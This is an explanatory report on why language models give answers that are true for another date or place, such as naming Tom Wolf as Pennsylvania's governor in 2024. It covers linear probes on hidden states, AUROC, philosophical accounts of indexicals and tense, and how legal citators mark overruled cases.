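# Detecting AI claims that were true elsewhere or earlier but are not true here and now

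## How a correct statement becomes a wrong answer

Chatbots run on large language models, which are programs that write text by predicting, one piece at a time, what comes next. A model learns to do this from a very large collection of documents from many years and countries. Much of the information in them is correct only for a particular time and place, such as who runs a government, what the tax rate is, or whether a landlord may keep a deposit. A model can therefore give an answer that was correct when and where someone wrote it but is wrong for the person asking. Research on detecting these errors looks inside the model for a trace of the wrong scope (the time and place a claim is about) that a monitoring tool could read before anyone relies on the answer.

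This report uses the claim "Tom Wolf is the governor of Pennsylvania" as its example throughout. Wolf took office in January 2015, and Josh Shapiro succeeded him on January 17, 2023. Shapiro was still the incumbent in late October 2026, when Roach (2026), in *Pa. law doesn't regulate AI-generated candidates in election ads*, reported on a campaign ad that showed an AI-generated likeness of him. The claim was true for eight years and has been false since, and Wolf never governed neighboring Ohio. The example comes from Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Forgetting*, who asked Llama-2-7B-Chat, an older model from Meta, who governs Pennsylvania in 2024. It answered "Wolf", which doesn't look like an error because Wolf is a real person who held the office.

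A statement about the law can also be correct in one place and wrong in another. In Ohio, people may generally record their own phone calls without telling the other party. Section 2933.52 of the Ohio Revised Code, *Interception of wire, oral or electronic communications*, exempts a private person who takes part in the call, as long as the purpose is not a crime or some other injury. Pennsylvania's general exemption requires the prior consent of all parties, according to the text that the legal publisher FindLaw gives as current on January 1, 2025, though there are narrower exceptions, such as recording telemarketers to enforce the rules against them. Someone in Pittsburgh who follows the Ohio rule risks criminal and civil penalties, according to the *Reporter's Recording Guide* from the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press.

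The question about the governor names its state, while "May I record this call?" leaves the state open. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a multilingual test of language models, sorts questions on this basis. A question is "region-conditional" if people in several regions could plausibly ask it and need different answers because their local rules differ. Questions about one region with a single fixed answer, including questions about heads of state, go into another class. This works for place, but heads of state change over time, so time and place need separate fields.

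### Truth at a time and in a place

Let p be a claim with its date and place taken out, such as "Tom Wolf is the governor". Write v(p, t, s) for its truth value at time t in place s, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Then:

- v(p, 2020, Pennsylvania) = 1
- v(p, 2024, Pennsylvania) = 0
- v(p, 2020, Ohio) = 0

In 2025, the statement "a party to a call may record it without asking the others" is true in Ohio but false in Pennsylvania, leaving exceptions aside. The truth of "7 is a prime number" does not depend on time or place.

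Earlier work used similar notation with one slot at a time. *SituatedQA* (Zhang and Choi, 2021) pairs each question with either a date or a location and asks for the answer that is correct for that date or place. The answer to "When was the last time states were created?" is 1959 in the United States and 1996 in Nigeria. Zhang and Choi estimated that roughly 16.5% of the questions in NQ-Open, a widely used question set, have answers that depend on when or where someone asks. Elbadry and colleagues represent a fact as a list of office-holders with start and end dates, so the right answer stays constant within each term and changes at the handover. A statute needs both slots because it varies by state and legislatures amend it.

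Suppose a question is about time t₀ and place s₀. An answer p is wrong when v(p, t₀, s₀) = 0, and the values of v for p at other times and places show what kind of wrong answer it is.

| Kind of error | What else holds of p | Answer to "Who governs Pennsylvania in 2024?" | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stale | v(p, t, s₀) = 1 at some earlier t | Tom Wolf | Refresh: look up the holder at t₀ |
| Out-of-place | v(p, t₀, s) = 1 in some other s | Mike DeWine, governor of Ohio | Re-scope: establish which place the question concerns |
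| Fabricated | v(p, t, s) = 0 at every t and s on record | A name that no state has had as governor | Discard |

These errors need different remedies. "Wolf" is a correct answer to a question about 2020, and a newer source would update it to "Shapiro". A newer source would not help the caller in Pittsburgh, because the latest edition of the Ohio code will repeat the same recording rule. The missing information is the caller's location. An invented name is not correct for any date or place, so there is nothing to repair. A detector that only reports "probably wrong" leaves the user to guess which remedy applies.

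Some answers fit more than one row. "Tom Wolf", given for Ohio in 2024, is wrong in both time and place, and needs both repairs. The words "on record" also matter, because a gap in the record can make a stale answer look fabricated. A record with no field for place can do the same to an answer that is true elsewhere. Elbadry and colleagues sort answers into five classes and count any name missing from the timeline of the office in question as confabulated, which would put DeWine in the same class as an invented person.

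Out-of-place answers have had less attention than stale ones, but a recent audit suggests how they arise. In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) gave seven American and Chinese models 60 short prompts on matters such as unemployment insurance, in English and in Mandarin, without naming a country. A bilingual annotator labeled which country each of the 2,520 responses assumed, and a second coder rechecked a sample of 150. When the instructions demanded a single answer, 74.5% of the responses to English prompts used an American framework and 53.3% of those to Chinese prompts used a Chinese one. Without that demand, many responses compared several countries or stayed general. The audit measured assumptions rather than errors, since the prompts didn't come from real users in known locations. Still, such an assumption will mislead an immigrant who asks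 about local law in their first language. Wang and Suresh recommend that systems ask for the user's location or state the assumed scope at the start of the answer.

### Three dates

Behind the answer "Wolf" stand three dates that are easy to run together. A newspaper article from 2018 that mentions Governor Wolf has a date of its own, the date of the source text. The training cutoff is the latest date that the model's training data cover, which Elbadry and colleagues put at September 2022 for Llama-2. The date of the question is the time it asks about, here 2024; if the question names no date, it is normally the day of asking. The article was correct when it appeared and still correct at the cutoff. It went out of date four months later. (Whoever grades the answer brings in a further date, that of the answer key, in this case a copy of the public database Wikidata from April 2026.)

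Training mostly discards the first of these dates. In *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*, Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021) explain that a model trained on both "LeBron James plays for the Cavaliers" and "LeBron James plays for the Lakers", with nothing to show which is older, may end up with low confidence in both. They put the year in front of each training text. On a set of facts that change over time, a score for word overlap with the right answer rose from 28.1 to 29.6 for years inside the training period, and from 19.8 to 22.2 for the two years after it. These gains were modest, but there was a larger benefit when updating the model, which took 30 times fewer training steps than starting again and did not erase the older facts.

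A model's training cutoff is not always a single, definite date. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, *LLMLagBench* (2025) lists a declared cutoff of July 2024, a cutoff of September 2023 measured from the model's answers about dated events, and a cutoff of September 2021 given by the model. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) adds that a developer's stated date may cover only the main body of training text, while data on users' preferences introduces later material. A model's knowledge can also be more current for some facts than for others. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) checked 18 recurring facts in two small models and found that some answers were current at the cutoff, some had been true years earlier, and others were made up.

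A model can give a stale answer even when its training data covered the change. Drift, a change in the world after the training cutoff, explains Llama-2's "Wolf" but not the results in *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026). *ViAdminShift* tested 67 models with questions about old addresses in Vietnam, where a reform on July 1, 2025 cut the number of provinces from 63 to 34. At least 20 models, including GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5, gave the new province in half or more of the test cases when the question mentioned the reform, so their training data must have covered it. Asked plainly, 14 of those 20 gave the new province alone at most 11% of the time. Putting a month and year in front of the question raised this to as much as 100%. Stating today's date in the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) did much less. With step-by-step reasoning switched off, 10 of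 12 models still named only the old province in 68–100% of cases.

An old address may nudge a model toward the old map, so these figures are probably somewhat higher than they would be for a neutral question. Even so, the fact had changed before the cutoff and the newer answer was retrievable, but the model gave the older one. A detector built to catch drift would be correct not to flag such an answer, even though the answer is wrong. In this case, adding a date to the question can be enough to refresh the answer.

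### Hidden states, probes and AUROC

A model first splits a question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers. In Llama-2-7B, each vector has 4,096 entries. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 32 in that model. Each layer adds a correction to every vector, computed partly from the tokens that came before. A token's vector at a given layer is its hidden state, also called an activation, and the running sum across layers is the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, picks the next token, and repeats the process.

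The numbers in a hidden state come without labels. To find out whether they carry some property, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that takes the hidden state h as input. A linear probe computes

σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Here w is a list of weights, one for each entry of h, and b is a constant. The product w·h multiplies matching entries and adds the results, and σ converts w·h + b into a score between 0 and 1. For example, suppose h = (0.5, −1.0, 2.0), w = (1.2, 0.4, 0.9) and b = −1. Then w·h = 0.6 − 0.4 + 1.8 = 2.0, adding b gives 1.0, and the score is σ(1.0) ≈ 0.73. Training adjusts w and b on labeled examples until the scores fit the labels as closely as possible, without changing the language model. If the labels are "true" and "false", the result is a truth probe, and w is its truth direction.

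A probe will use whatever separates the labeled examples, which may not be the property the researcher intended. If every stale example mentions 2024 and every sound one mentions 2020, a probe can score perfectly by detecting the year.

The usual measure of success is AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. Suppose three stale answers (the positive cases) score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three up-to-date answers score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The stale answer scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, all except 0.4 and 0.6, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

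An AUROC like that can make a detector look better than it is, because AUROC doesn't account for how rare the positive cases are. If 10 of 1,000 answers are stale, a threshold that catches 9 of them and wrongly flags a tenth of the rest raises 108 alarms, of which 99 are false. The score also applies only to the comparison it was measured on. A truth probe that separates correct names from invented ones almost perfectly has not yet been tested on names that used to be correct, such as Tom Wolf.

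There is good evidence that hidden states carry information related to time. In *MULAN*, Fierro, Garneau and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes to distinguish facts that can change (mutable) from facts that can't (immutable). On types of fact absent from the training examples, the probes separated mutable facts from immutable facts with a single answer at an accuracy of roughly 0.85 to 0.9, against 0.64 for a classifier given only the wording of the templates. But mutability is a property of governorships in general. A probe that detects it could not distinguish 2020, when the claim about Wolf was true, from 2024, when it was false, because it would mark the claim as changeable in both years.

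A usable signal would have to follow v itself. For "Tom Wolf is the governor", the signal should drop when the date moves from 2020 to 2024, or when the date stays at 2020 and the state changes from Pennsylvania to Ohio. For "Harrisburg is the state capital", it should change with the state but not with the year. A probe that only reacts to the token "2024" fails on Harrisburg because its output changes with the year. A probe that detects only whether a fact can change fails on Wolf, since the governorship is equally changeable in both years and both states. Does any signal inside a language model depend on t and s in this way?

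## Philosophical accounts of truth relative to time and place

In the notation v(p, t, s), "Tom Wolf is the governor" is one claim whose truth changes with the date and place, but the notation doesn't specify which date and place to use. The date could be any of the three behind an answer, or the moment when someone reads it. Philosophers of language have argued for half a century about how the truth of a sentence depends on times and places. Their distinctions help clarify what a "truth" signal inside a model could indicate.

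### Context of use and circumstance of evaluation

The standard vocabulary comes from the philosopher David Kaplan's *Demonstratives* (1989). Kaplan starts from indexicals, words such as "I", "here", "now" and "yesterday", which refer to different things depending on who uses them, where and when. If two people say "I was insulted yesterday" on different days, they say different things. Kaplan calls what is said the content, and the rule that determines the content in each situation the character. The character of "I" is the rule that it refers to whoever is speaking or writing.

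A sentence therefore gets its truth value in two steps, each with its own input:

- Character: context of use (speaker, time, place) → content
- Content: circumstance of evaluation (a possible state of the world, usually a time, perhaps a place) → true or false

The two inputs look alike, and earlier theories, including Kaplan's own, used a single list of features for both. The sentence "I am here now" shows why that fails. Anyone who says it is right, but it isn't a necessary truth, since Kaplan, who was delivering the paper in Portland, might have been at home in the garden. If the list allows combinations in which the speaker is somewhere else at the time, "I am here now" counts as an ordinary fact, like "David Kaplan is in Portland on 26 March 1977". If the list excludes them, "Necessarily, I am here now" becomes a truth of logic, although it is false.

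Suppose a newspaper in Harrisburg printed "Our governor is Tom Wolf" in 2018. The context of use is a writer in Pennsylvania, so "our" refers to Pennsylvania, and the content is that Wolf is governor of Pennsylvania. That content is true in the circumstances of 2018 and false in those of 2024. If a newspaper in Columbus had printed the same words, the content would have been that Wolf is governor of Ohio, which is false in both years. In this example, the place fixes the content, which is then evaluated as true or false at a given time. A model given the sentence without its byline and date lacks both the place and the time.

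Copying a sentence doesn't always preserve what its writer said. The logician Gottlob Frege noticed that if a person says something using the word "today" and wants to say the same thing tomorrow, they have to use "yesterday" instead, and Kaplan builds this into the theory. A model that reproduces the Harrisburg sentence in 2024 keeps the words, but the reader will take them to be about 2024. A faithful report would be "Wolf was the governor in 2018". Kaplan remarks that a sentence such as "All persons alive in 1977 will have died by 2077" expresses the same thing no matter who uses it or when, which makes such sentences useful for historical records.

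David Lewis arrived at a similar scheme in *Index, Context, and Content* (1980) by asking how a long sentence depends on the shorter ones inside it. "Somewhere the sun is shining" can be true under a cloudy sky, because "somewhere" shifts the place at which we judge the rest of the sentence. "There have been dogs" shifts the time. Lewis gathered the features that such phrases can shift into an index. As Glanzberg and King (2019), in *Binding, Compositionality, and Semantic Values*, present it, an index consists of a time t, a location ℓ, a standard of precision r (France is hexagonal, but not strictly speaking) and a possible world w, meaning a complete way things could be. A sentence S is true or false at a context c together with an index. To recover what a speaker asserted, Lewis lets the context fill in everything except the world:

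proposition expressed by S in c = {w : S is true at c and ⟨t_c, ℓ_c, r_c, w⟩}

For the 2018 article, this is the set of worlds in which Wolf governs Pennsylvania in 2018, which includes the actual world. For the same words in a 2024 answer, it is the set of worlds in which he governs Pennsylvania in 2024, which does not include the actual world.

Lewis called that set the horizontal content and defined another, the diagonal content, for speakers who may be unsure of their own situation. The diagonal content is the set of worlds that could be actual, for all the speaker knows, and in which the sentence is true as uttered there, at whatever time the speaker occupies in that world. Brogaard (2017), in *Time and Tense*, shows with an example why one might want both. John falls into a coma after a car accident on December 24, 2014, when Mary is three weeks from giving birth. He wakes four months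 later, thinks it is still December, and says of Mary, "She is pregnant." The horizontal content is that Mary is pregnant in April 2015, which is false, and which John would never have believed because the baby was due in January. The diagonal content includes the worlds in which John woke within days, and those are the worlds he has in mind. A stale AI answer resembles John's remark, with the training cutoff in place of the accident.

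### Does a proposition include its date?

Philosophers use "proposition" for what a person asserts or believes, and they disagree about whether a proposition must specify a time. Richard (1982), in *Tense, Propositions, and Meanings*, defines the two positions using the sentence "Nixon is president". Temporalists hold that the sentence expresses the same proposition in 1970 and in 1980, and that this proposition was true in 1970 but false in 1980. Eternalists hold that the sentence contains an implicit "now", so in 1970 it expresses a proposition about 1970, which is always true, and in 1980 it expresses a different proposition about 1980, which is always false.

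Kaplan's argument for temporalism turns on tense. An operator, in the sense used here, is a phrase such as "it was the case that", which attaches to a sentence and makes a new one. Brogaard lays the argument out in steps, which come to this:

1. English has tense operators that make a difference to truth.
2. Tense operators work on propositions.
3. A tense operator makes no difference to a proposition with a fixed date.
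4. So some propositions have no fixed date.

In 2024, "Tom Wolf was the governor of Pennsylvania" is true and "Tom Wolf is the governor of Pennsylvania" is false. Suppose the present-tense sentence already meant that Wolf is governor in 2024. Then the past-tense sentence, read as "it was the case that Tom Wolf is the governor of Pennsylvania", would be true only if it had been true at some earlier time, such as 2020, that Wolf is governor in 2024. That was false then too, so the past-tense sentence would be false, when in fact it is true.

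Jeffrey King replies that English has no such operators. He treats tense as a quantifier, an expression of the form "there is a time t such that". "Wolf was the governor" then means that Wolf is governor at some time t before now. On this view, every proposition can keep its date, and the past tense still contributes to the sentence's meaning. As linguistic evidence, Glanzberg and King cite "Every fugitive is now in jail", where the noun concerns an earlier time than the verb and there is no inner sentence for an operator to attach to. Brogaard reports another of King's examples, "Yesterday, John turned off the stove". If "yesterday" and the past tense were two operators, one inside the other, the sentence would be true if John turned the stove off ten days ago.

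Brogaard answers the stove example by merging the past tense and "yesterday" into a single operator, "it was the case yesterday that", and thinks that evidence about tense alone won't decide between the two camps. Glanzberg and King don't claim that their argument is conclusive either, because sufficiently elaborate operators can do what quantifiers do. They base their case on how languages happen to work, and accept that a language could have evolved differently.

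Richard accepts tense operators but denies that they apply to propositions. They could instead apply to linguistic meanings, which Richard takes to be characters in Kaplan's sense, or rules that determine which proposition a sentence expresses in a given context. Tense would then apply to the rule before the rule produces a proposition, so the resulting proposition can have a fixed date. For a small formal language, Richard shows that operators on meanings validate exactly the same formulas as operators on propositions, so the logic of tense gives no reason to prefer Kaplan's version.

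Richard had also attacked temporalism directly in 1981. Suppose Mary once believed that Nixon was president, and she still believes everything she once believed. Most people would say it doesn't follow that she believes Nixon is president now, since she may know that he left office. But if she once believed a proposition that specifies no date, and she still believes it, then she does believe that Nixon is president. An eternalist avoids this result by saying that Mary believed Nixon was president at a certain date, which she still correctly believes.

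Brogaard replies that other arguments of the same form sound fine. For example, if John dreamed yesterday that he was the president of the United States, and he is now dreaming the same thing, then he is dreaming that he is the president. Perhaps the Nixon version sounds wrong only because its conclusion makes Mary look foolish. Brogaard adds that "still believe" has two readings. Someone who took John for a firefighter four years ago and now says "I still believe it" may mean that John is one today, or only that he was one then. A wife who says that after thirty years of marriage she "still believed he was a police officer", when her husband had lost the job two years in, plainly means that she thought he still had it.

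The statement that a model "still has" Wolf as governor is ambiguous in the same way. The network may have stored something equivalent to "Wolf, governor, 2015 to 2023", which remains correct, or "Wolf, governor" with no date, which gives an outdated answer once the office changes hands. Brogaard observes that people often store information, such as phone numbers, without dates.

We can score answers without settling the dispute between temporalists and eternalists. The notation v(p, t, s) is temporalist, but an eternalist can move t and s inside p and get the same truth values. Finding out how a network stores a fact takes experiments, because we can't infer it from the grammar of English tense.

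### Places that no word mentions

"It's raining" raises the same problem for place. Rain falls somewhere, but no word in the sentence stands for the location. John Perry called such a location an unarticulated constituent, meaning a part of what the speaker says that no part of the sentence expresses. Esnaola stresses that Perry included the location in the remark's truth conditions and did not rely on propositions whose truth is relative to a place. In *Demonstratives*, by contrast, "It is raining" seems to be neutral about location, so one can ask whether the same content would be true in Pakistan. *The Myth of Unarticulated Constituents* (2005) also defends a location-neutral proposition, and explains the search for a location as something hearers typically do.

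Legal statements often leave out their jurisdiction. For example, one speaker in Columbus and another in Pittsburgh might each say, "A party to a call may record it without asking the others." On Perry's account, the first speaker has made a claim about Ohio and the second a claim about Pennsylvania. On the neutral account, both have made the same claim, which is true in Ohio and false in Pennsylvania. The Pittsburgh speaker is wrong on both accounts, but a reader can't tell this from the words alone.

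Perry also considers people who know the facts but not their own position among them. In one of Perry's examples, Jane tells a colleague that the Promotion Committee meeting starts at noon. Then she sees on her watch that noon is seconds away, says "The Promotion Committee meeting starts now", and runs off. "Noon" and "now" refer to the same time, so both remarks seem to express the same proposition, yet only the one with "now" explains why she ran. Perry calls "now" an essential indexical because replacing it with a name for the same time loses the explanation. As Ball puts Perry's point in *Can There Be Indexical Thoughts*, someone can know all the non-indexical information and still lack the indexical information.

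So dated records don't fully solve the problem of stale answers. A model with a perfect list of Pennsylvania's governors, including each one's first and last day in office, could work out who governed on March 1, 2020. To work out who governs now, it would also need today's date, which isn't in the list. (Researchers can intervene on the network to test whether a model represents a "current year" at all.) For the caller in Pittsburgh, the missing fact is the caller's location rather than the date.

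### Truth for the speaker and truth for the judge

A sentence can be true on one date and false on another without its truth depending on who is judging it. The philosopher John MacFarlane distinguishes two views on this point. Nonindexical contextualism holds that a sentence can have the same content in every context, while each use of it is true or false according to the circumstances of that use. Assessment sensitivity, a more radical idea, makes the truth of even a single use depend on the context of assessment, the situation of the person judging it. MacFarlane has applied it to remarks about what is tasty and to predictions. If someone says today, "There will be a sea battle tomorrow," the prediction might be neither true nor false as judged today, but true as judged tomorrow when the battle is under way.

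Let u be the situation in which someone uses the claim p, and a the situation in which someone judges that use. On nonindexical contextualism, the use is true when v(p, t_u, s_u) = 1, regardless of a. If the time were assessment-sensitive, the test would be v(p, t_a, s_a) = 1. A reader who opened the 2018 newspaper in 2024 would then have to call its report about Governor Wolf false, and the editor would owe a correction. People don't judge archived reports that way. The report was true and the model's 2024 answer is false because they are uses of the same sentence at different dates.

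Nonindexical contextualism is therefore enough for ordinary stale answers and, by the same reasoning, for out-of-place ones. It also handles saved answers. A 2022 chat that named Wolf was right at the time, and a person who relies on it in 2024 is using the sentence in a new context. Retroactive overruling is harder because a later court can change what counts as having been the law at an earlier date.

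Herman Cappelen and John Hawthorne object to the idea that people assert time-neutral contents. Brogaard describes their test, which uses reports of agreement and disagreement. If one person says "Mary has had enough" about cake and another says it about her marriage, we can't report that they agree that Mary has had enough, so the words must have had different contents. Suppose John explains Bill's absence from the pub last week by saying "Bill has died", and Janet separately explains why Bill's children got no inheritance last year by saying "Bill hasn't died". It would be odd to report that John and Janet disagreed about whether Bill had died. Yet if both remarks had the same time-neutral content, John would have asserted what Janet denied. In the running example, a reporter who wrote "Wolf is the governor" in 2018 and a clerk who says "Wolf is not the governor" in 2024 don't disagree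 either.

Brogaard replies that two people disagree only if one denies what the other asserts and they are in the same conversation, or act as if they were. In Brogaard's example, John and Janet use fully dated sentences about whether Bill died at 2 p.m. on December 11, 2010, but in separate conversations. The report that they had a disagreement still sounds false, although nobody doubts that the content is the same. That weakens the test, but the example is not entirely convincing, because two historians who have never met can surely disagree about the date of a battle. A nonindexical contextualist can answer more simply that people disagree when they can't both be right, and that the reporter and the clerk are both right, each at the date of speaking.

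Brogaard also gives a case against eternalism. One person says on the phone, "John is a firefighter", while John's boss is firing him behind a closed door. The listener, outside the door, replies, "I guess you are right. But John is not a firefighter." This reply sounds odd. If the first speaker had meant "at this exact moment", it would sound normal, because the claim about that moment would still be true. The eternalist can answer that the present tense covers the whole conversation, but Brogaard doubts that anyone can say in general how long a period it covers.

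### Four things a truth signal could track

These distinctions turn the phrase "the model represents this as true" into at least four different hypotheses. Suppose a researcher finds a direction in the hidden states that separates true statements from false ones. The direction could be tracking:

- truth in the source's context, meaning the date and place of the text the model learned from
- truth at the training cutoff
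- truth at the date and place given in the prompt
- truth for the reader, here and now

The table applies them to the answer "Tom Wolf". The source is the 2018 Pennsylvania newspaper article, the cutoff is September 2022, as for Llama-2, and the reader is in Pittsburgh in 2024. A cutoff gives only a date, so the cutoff row uses the place from the question.

| What the signal tracks | Date and place used | "Who governed Pennsylvania in 2020?" | "Who governs Pennsylvania in 2024?" | "Who governed Ohio in 2020?" |
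|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth in the source's context | 2018, Pennsylvania | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Truth at the training cutoff | September 2022, place in the question | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Truth at the date and place in the prompt | As the question states | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Truth for the reader now | 2024, Pennsylvania | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only truth at the date and place in the prompt grades all three answers correctly. A signal for truth in the source's context would still separate "Tom Wolf" from an invented name, which is useful for detecting fabrication, but it would accept both the stale answer and the wrong answer about Ohio. A signal for truth at the cutoff would catch the Ohio mistake but miss the stale answer. Someone about to write to the governor's office needs an answer that is true for them now, but grading by that standard would mark down a correct answer about 2020. When a question names no date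 or place, the reader's own are normally assumed, so truth at the prompt's date and place is then the same as truth for the reader now.

All four give the same value for "7 is a prime number", so a probe's perfect score on timeless statements is no evidence about which of the four it has detected. Distinguishing them requires statements for which the rows of the table differ.

### Two worlds with the same hidden state

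Some of these targets are out of reach for certain facts, however good the probe. Consider two possible worlds with exactly the same history up to September 2022. One is the actual world, where Josh Shapiro won the election that November. In the other, Shapiro's opponent, Doug Mastriano, won. A model whose training data end in September has the same weights in both worlds, because nothing in its training could reflect the result. Give both copies the statement "The governor of Pennsylvania in 2024 is Josh Shapiro". A network computes its hidden state h from its weights θ and the prompt x:

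h = f(θ, x)

Since θ and x are the same in both worlds, so is h. A probe g that reads h returns the same score g(h) and, with a fixed threshold, the same verdict. But the statement is true in the actual world and false in the other, so the verdict is wrong in one of them. A larger probe, or one that reads every layer, has the same problem, because the argument doesn't depend on how g works.

This assumes that nothing from after the split gets in by another route. "Cutoff" here must mean the last date of anything that shaped the weights, including later data on users' preferences that a developer's stated cutoff may leave out. The probe must also be the same in both worlds. If a researcher trains a probe in 2024 on labels from that year's list of governors, the labels will differ between the two worlds, and the probes may differ too. Such a probe might do well on the offices in its training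 data, but the information about who won comes from the researcher's labels and not from the hidden states.

The argument applies only to changes after the cutoff. It doesn't rule out a signal for truth in the source's context or truth at the cutoff, since these are the same in both worlds. It also doesn't explain the errors of the models in *ViAdminShift* that named Vietnam's old provinces even though their training data covered the reform. It often doesn't apply to out-of-place errors either. A model can learn the recording laws of both Ohio and Pennsylvania before its cutoff, so a prompt that names Pittsburgh could in principle produce a hidden state that marks the Ohio rule as wrong there.

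The same reasoning, however, applies within a single world when the prompt omits the time and place. Suppose a model with fixed weights receives only the question "Who governs Pennsylvania?" on Monday, January 16, 2023, and again on Wednesday. Its hidden state for the answer "Tom Wolf" is identical on both days, but Shapiro took office on Tuesday. Likewise, "May I record this call?" produces the same hidden state whether the user types it in Columbus or in Pittsburgh, although the law differs between the two cities. This is Perry's point about "now" and "here". The missing information is when and where the user is, and a probe can't recover it from a state that is the same for every user.

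Text in the prompt can help the probe distinguish the two worlds. If the prompt includes a news report of Shapiro's inauguration, x is no longer the same in both worlds, so the hidden states can differ. The report helps because a different one would have appeared if Mastriano had won. Someone could paste a forged report into the prompt in either world, so a forgery would not help the probe. A date in the prompt helps less than a real report, because the model can infer from it how much time has passed since the cutoff, but not what happened in that time.

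The argument also allows estimates of how likely a change is, because both worlds share the evidence for them. Pennsylvania's constitution bars a governor from a third consecutive term, so by September 2022 there was good reason to expect that Wolf would be out of office in 2024. A hidden state could encode that expectation and support a warning that "Wolf" is probably stale, but it could not encode who won. If, for example, the shared history made a Shapiro victory 70% likely, a probe could justifiably assign "Shapiro" a probability of at most 0.7 in both worlds.

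Such estimates can produce a respectable AUROC without identifying which facts changed. Suppose 30 of 100 claims about state governors have gone stale, but only 1 of 100 claims about state capitals has. A probe that gives every governor claim the same high score and every capital claim the same low score gets an AUROC of about 0.78, counting ties as half. Among the governor claims alone, its AUROC is 0.5, because it gives the 30 stale claims the same score as the 70 that are still true.

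## How legal citators record that authority has lost its force

A probe that gives every governor the same score, past or present, can't show which ones have left office. Someone has to record each change as it happens, and lawyers have kept such a record of court decisions for about 150 years. This record, called a citator, lists the later documents that cite a case and how each one treated it. Lawyers need it because American courts generally follow earlier decisions on the same question, so anyone who cites a case has to know whether a later court has rejected it.

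Kirschenfeld recounts in *Yellow Flag Fever* (2016) that in the early nineteenth century the jurist Joseph Story thought of marking a table of cases with letters such as D for "doubted" and O for "overruled". Frank Shepard, a publishing salesman, turned citation lists into a business in the 1870s, and for the next century his firm had no national rival, according to *Shepard's Outshines KeyCite as Reliable Citation Service for Legal Research* by LexisNexis, which now sells the service. LawShelf, a legal education site, describes how a lawyer using the printed volumes looked up a case by volume and page and found a column of later citations, some with a letter code beside them. Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' research service, introduced KeyCite in the 1990s, and Bloomberg Law has a third citator, BCite.

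### From a later opinion to a warning

Citators often pick up an overruling from a third case that mentions it. In Kirschenfeld's terms, the target case is the one a lawyer is checking, the acting case is the decision that changes its standing, and the citing case is a later opinion that mentions the change. In *Mulhall v. Advance Security* (1994), the target case, a federal appeals court ruled on an employment dispute. In 2003 the same court overruled part of that decision in a footnote to *Manders v. Lee*, the acting case. Later, in the citing case, a trial court cited *Mulhall* and added that *Manders* had overruled it "on other grounds", meaning on a point other than the one under discussion.

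The citator turns such passages into a warning in four steps:

1. A court publishes an opinion that cites the earlier case.
2. An editor, or in some services a program, reads the passage and chooses a treatment label.
3. The citator assigns a color to the label.
4. The earlier case displays a colored symbol, normally the one for its most serious treatment.

The table paraphrases definitions from LexisNexis' *Shepard's Signal Indicators and Analysis Phrases* and adds the ordinary legal meaning of "reversed".

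| Label | What happened | Color in Shepard's |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed | A higher court overturned the decision on appeal in the same dispute | Red |
| Overruled | A later case expressly rejected all or part of the earlier one | Red |
| Abrogated | A later case did so in effect, without saying it | Red |
| Superseded | New legislation or regulation replaced an older statute, regulation or order | Red |
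| Questioned | A later opinion doubted that the case is still valid, because of something that happened in between | Orange |
| Distinguished | A later court found the facts different, or found that they called for a different application of the law | Yellow |

Lawyers also call a case superseded when a statute changes the rule the court applied. The mildest label, "distinguished," means that a later court found the new dispute fell outside the earlier decision, which keeps its force where it applied before. Relying on a distinguished case is therefore closer to giving an out-of-place answer than a stale one.

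A citator also has to track the standing of later cases, because a warning can lose its force when the case that prompted it becomes doubtful. LexisNexis' *Shepard's Editorial Phrases* includes "abrogated by questionable precedent" for this situation and lowers the warning from red to a neutral blue.

### Which point, which court, which date

A red KeyCite flag means that a case is no longer good law for at least one of its points of law, according to Thomson Reuters' *About KeyCite Status Flags*. The rest of the case may still be good law, since a single opinion may settle several questions, and LexisNexis notes that courts rarely overrule a case on every point at once.

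The court matters too. An Ohio court that rejects a Pennsylvania decision has criticized it but can't overrule it. Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo (2024), in *When Precedents Clash*, define overruling formally for a system of courts in which some are above others. A later case s′ overrules an earlier case s when three conditions hold:

- s is a relevant precedent for s′.
- The court decides s′ the opposite way.
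- That court is above the one that decided s, or it is the same court and may depart from its own precedents.

The earlier case s counts as already overruled for a new case s* only if some such s′ came before s*. Whether a case counts as overruled therefore depends on the date. The definition is based on what the court decided, whatever words it used, so it covers both "overruled" and "abrogated".

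*Planned Parenthood v. Casey* shows how these parts fit together. Clinics had challenged Pennsylvania's restrictions on abortion. On June 29, 1992, the U.S. Supreme Court reaffirmed the central rule of *Roe v. Wade* (1973), that a state may not ban abortion before the fetus is viable. It also adopted a new test, whether a restriction places an "undue burden" on the woman. Under that test, the Court upheld a 24-hour waiting period and struck down a requirement that a married woman notify her husband.

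In the same opinion, the Court partly overruled a 1983 decision about an ordinance in Akron, Ohio. That decision had barred governments from requiring doctors to give patients certain information about abortion, and *Casey* rejected it on that point. But *Casey* also cited the Akron decision with approval for the rule that a law requiring parental consent must let a minor go to a judge instead. From 1992, a lawyer could still rely on the Akron case about parental consent but not about information for patients. A single red symbol can't show that difference. Thomson Reuters' *What is a citator?* describes KeyCite's red-striped flag, which now marks a case that is no longer good law on an identified point.

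On June 24, 2022, in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*, the Supreme Court held that the Constitution gives no right to abortion and overruled *Roe* and *Casey*. This removed the basis for what was left of the Akron decision, which the Court did not expressly overrule. *Casey* had also rejected doctors' objection that the information requirement violated their freedom of speech, and the Court relied on that ruling in an unrelated dispute in 2018. *Dobbs* overruled *Casey* without listing exceptions, but it did not discuss the speech ruling, so a lawyer can reasonably argue that this part of *Casey* survives.

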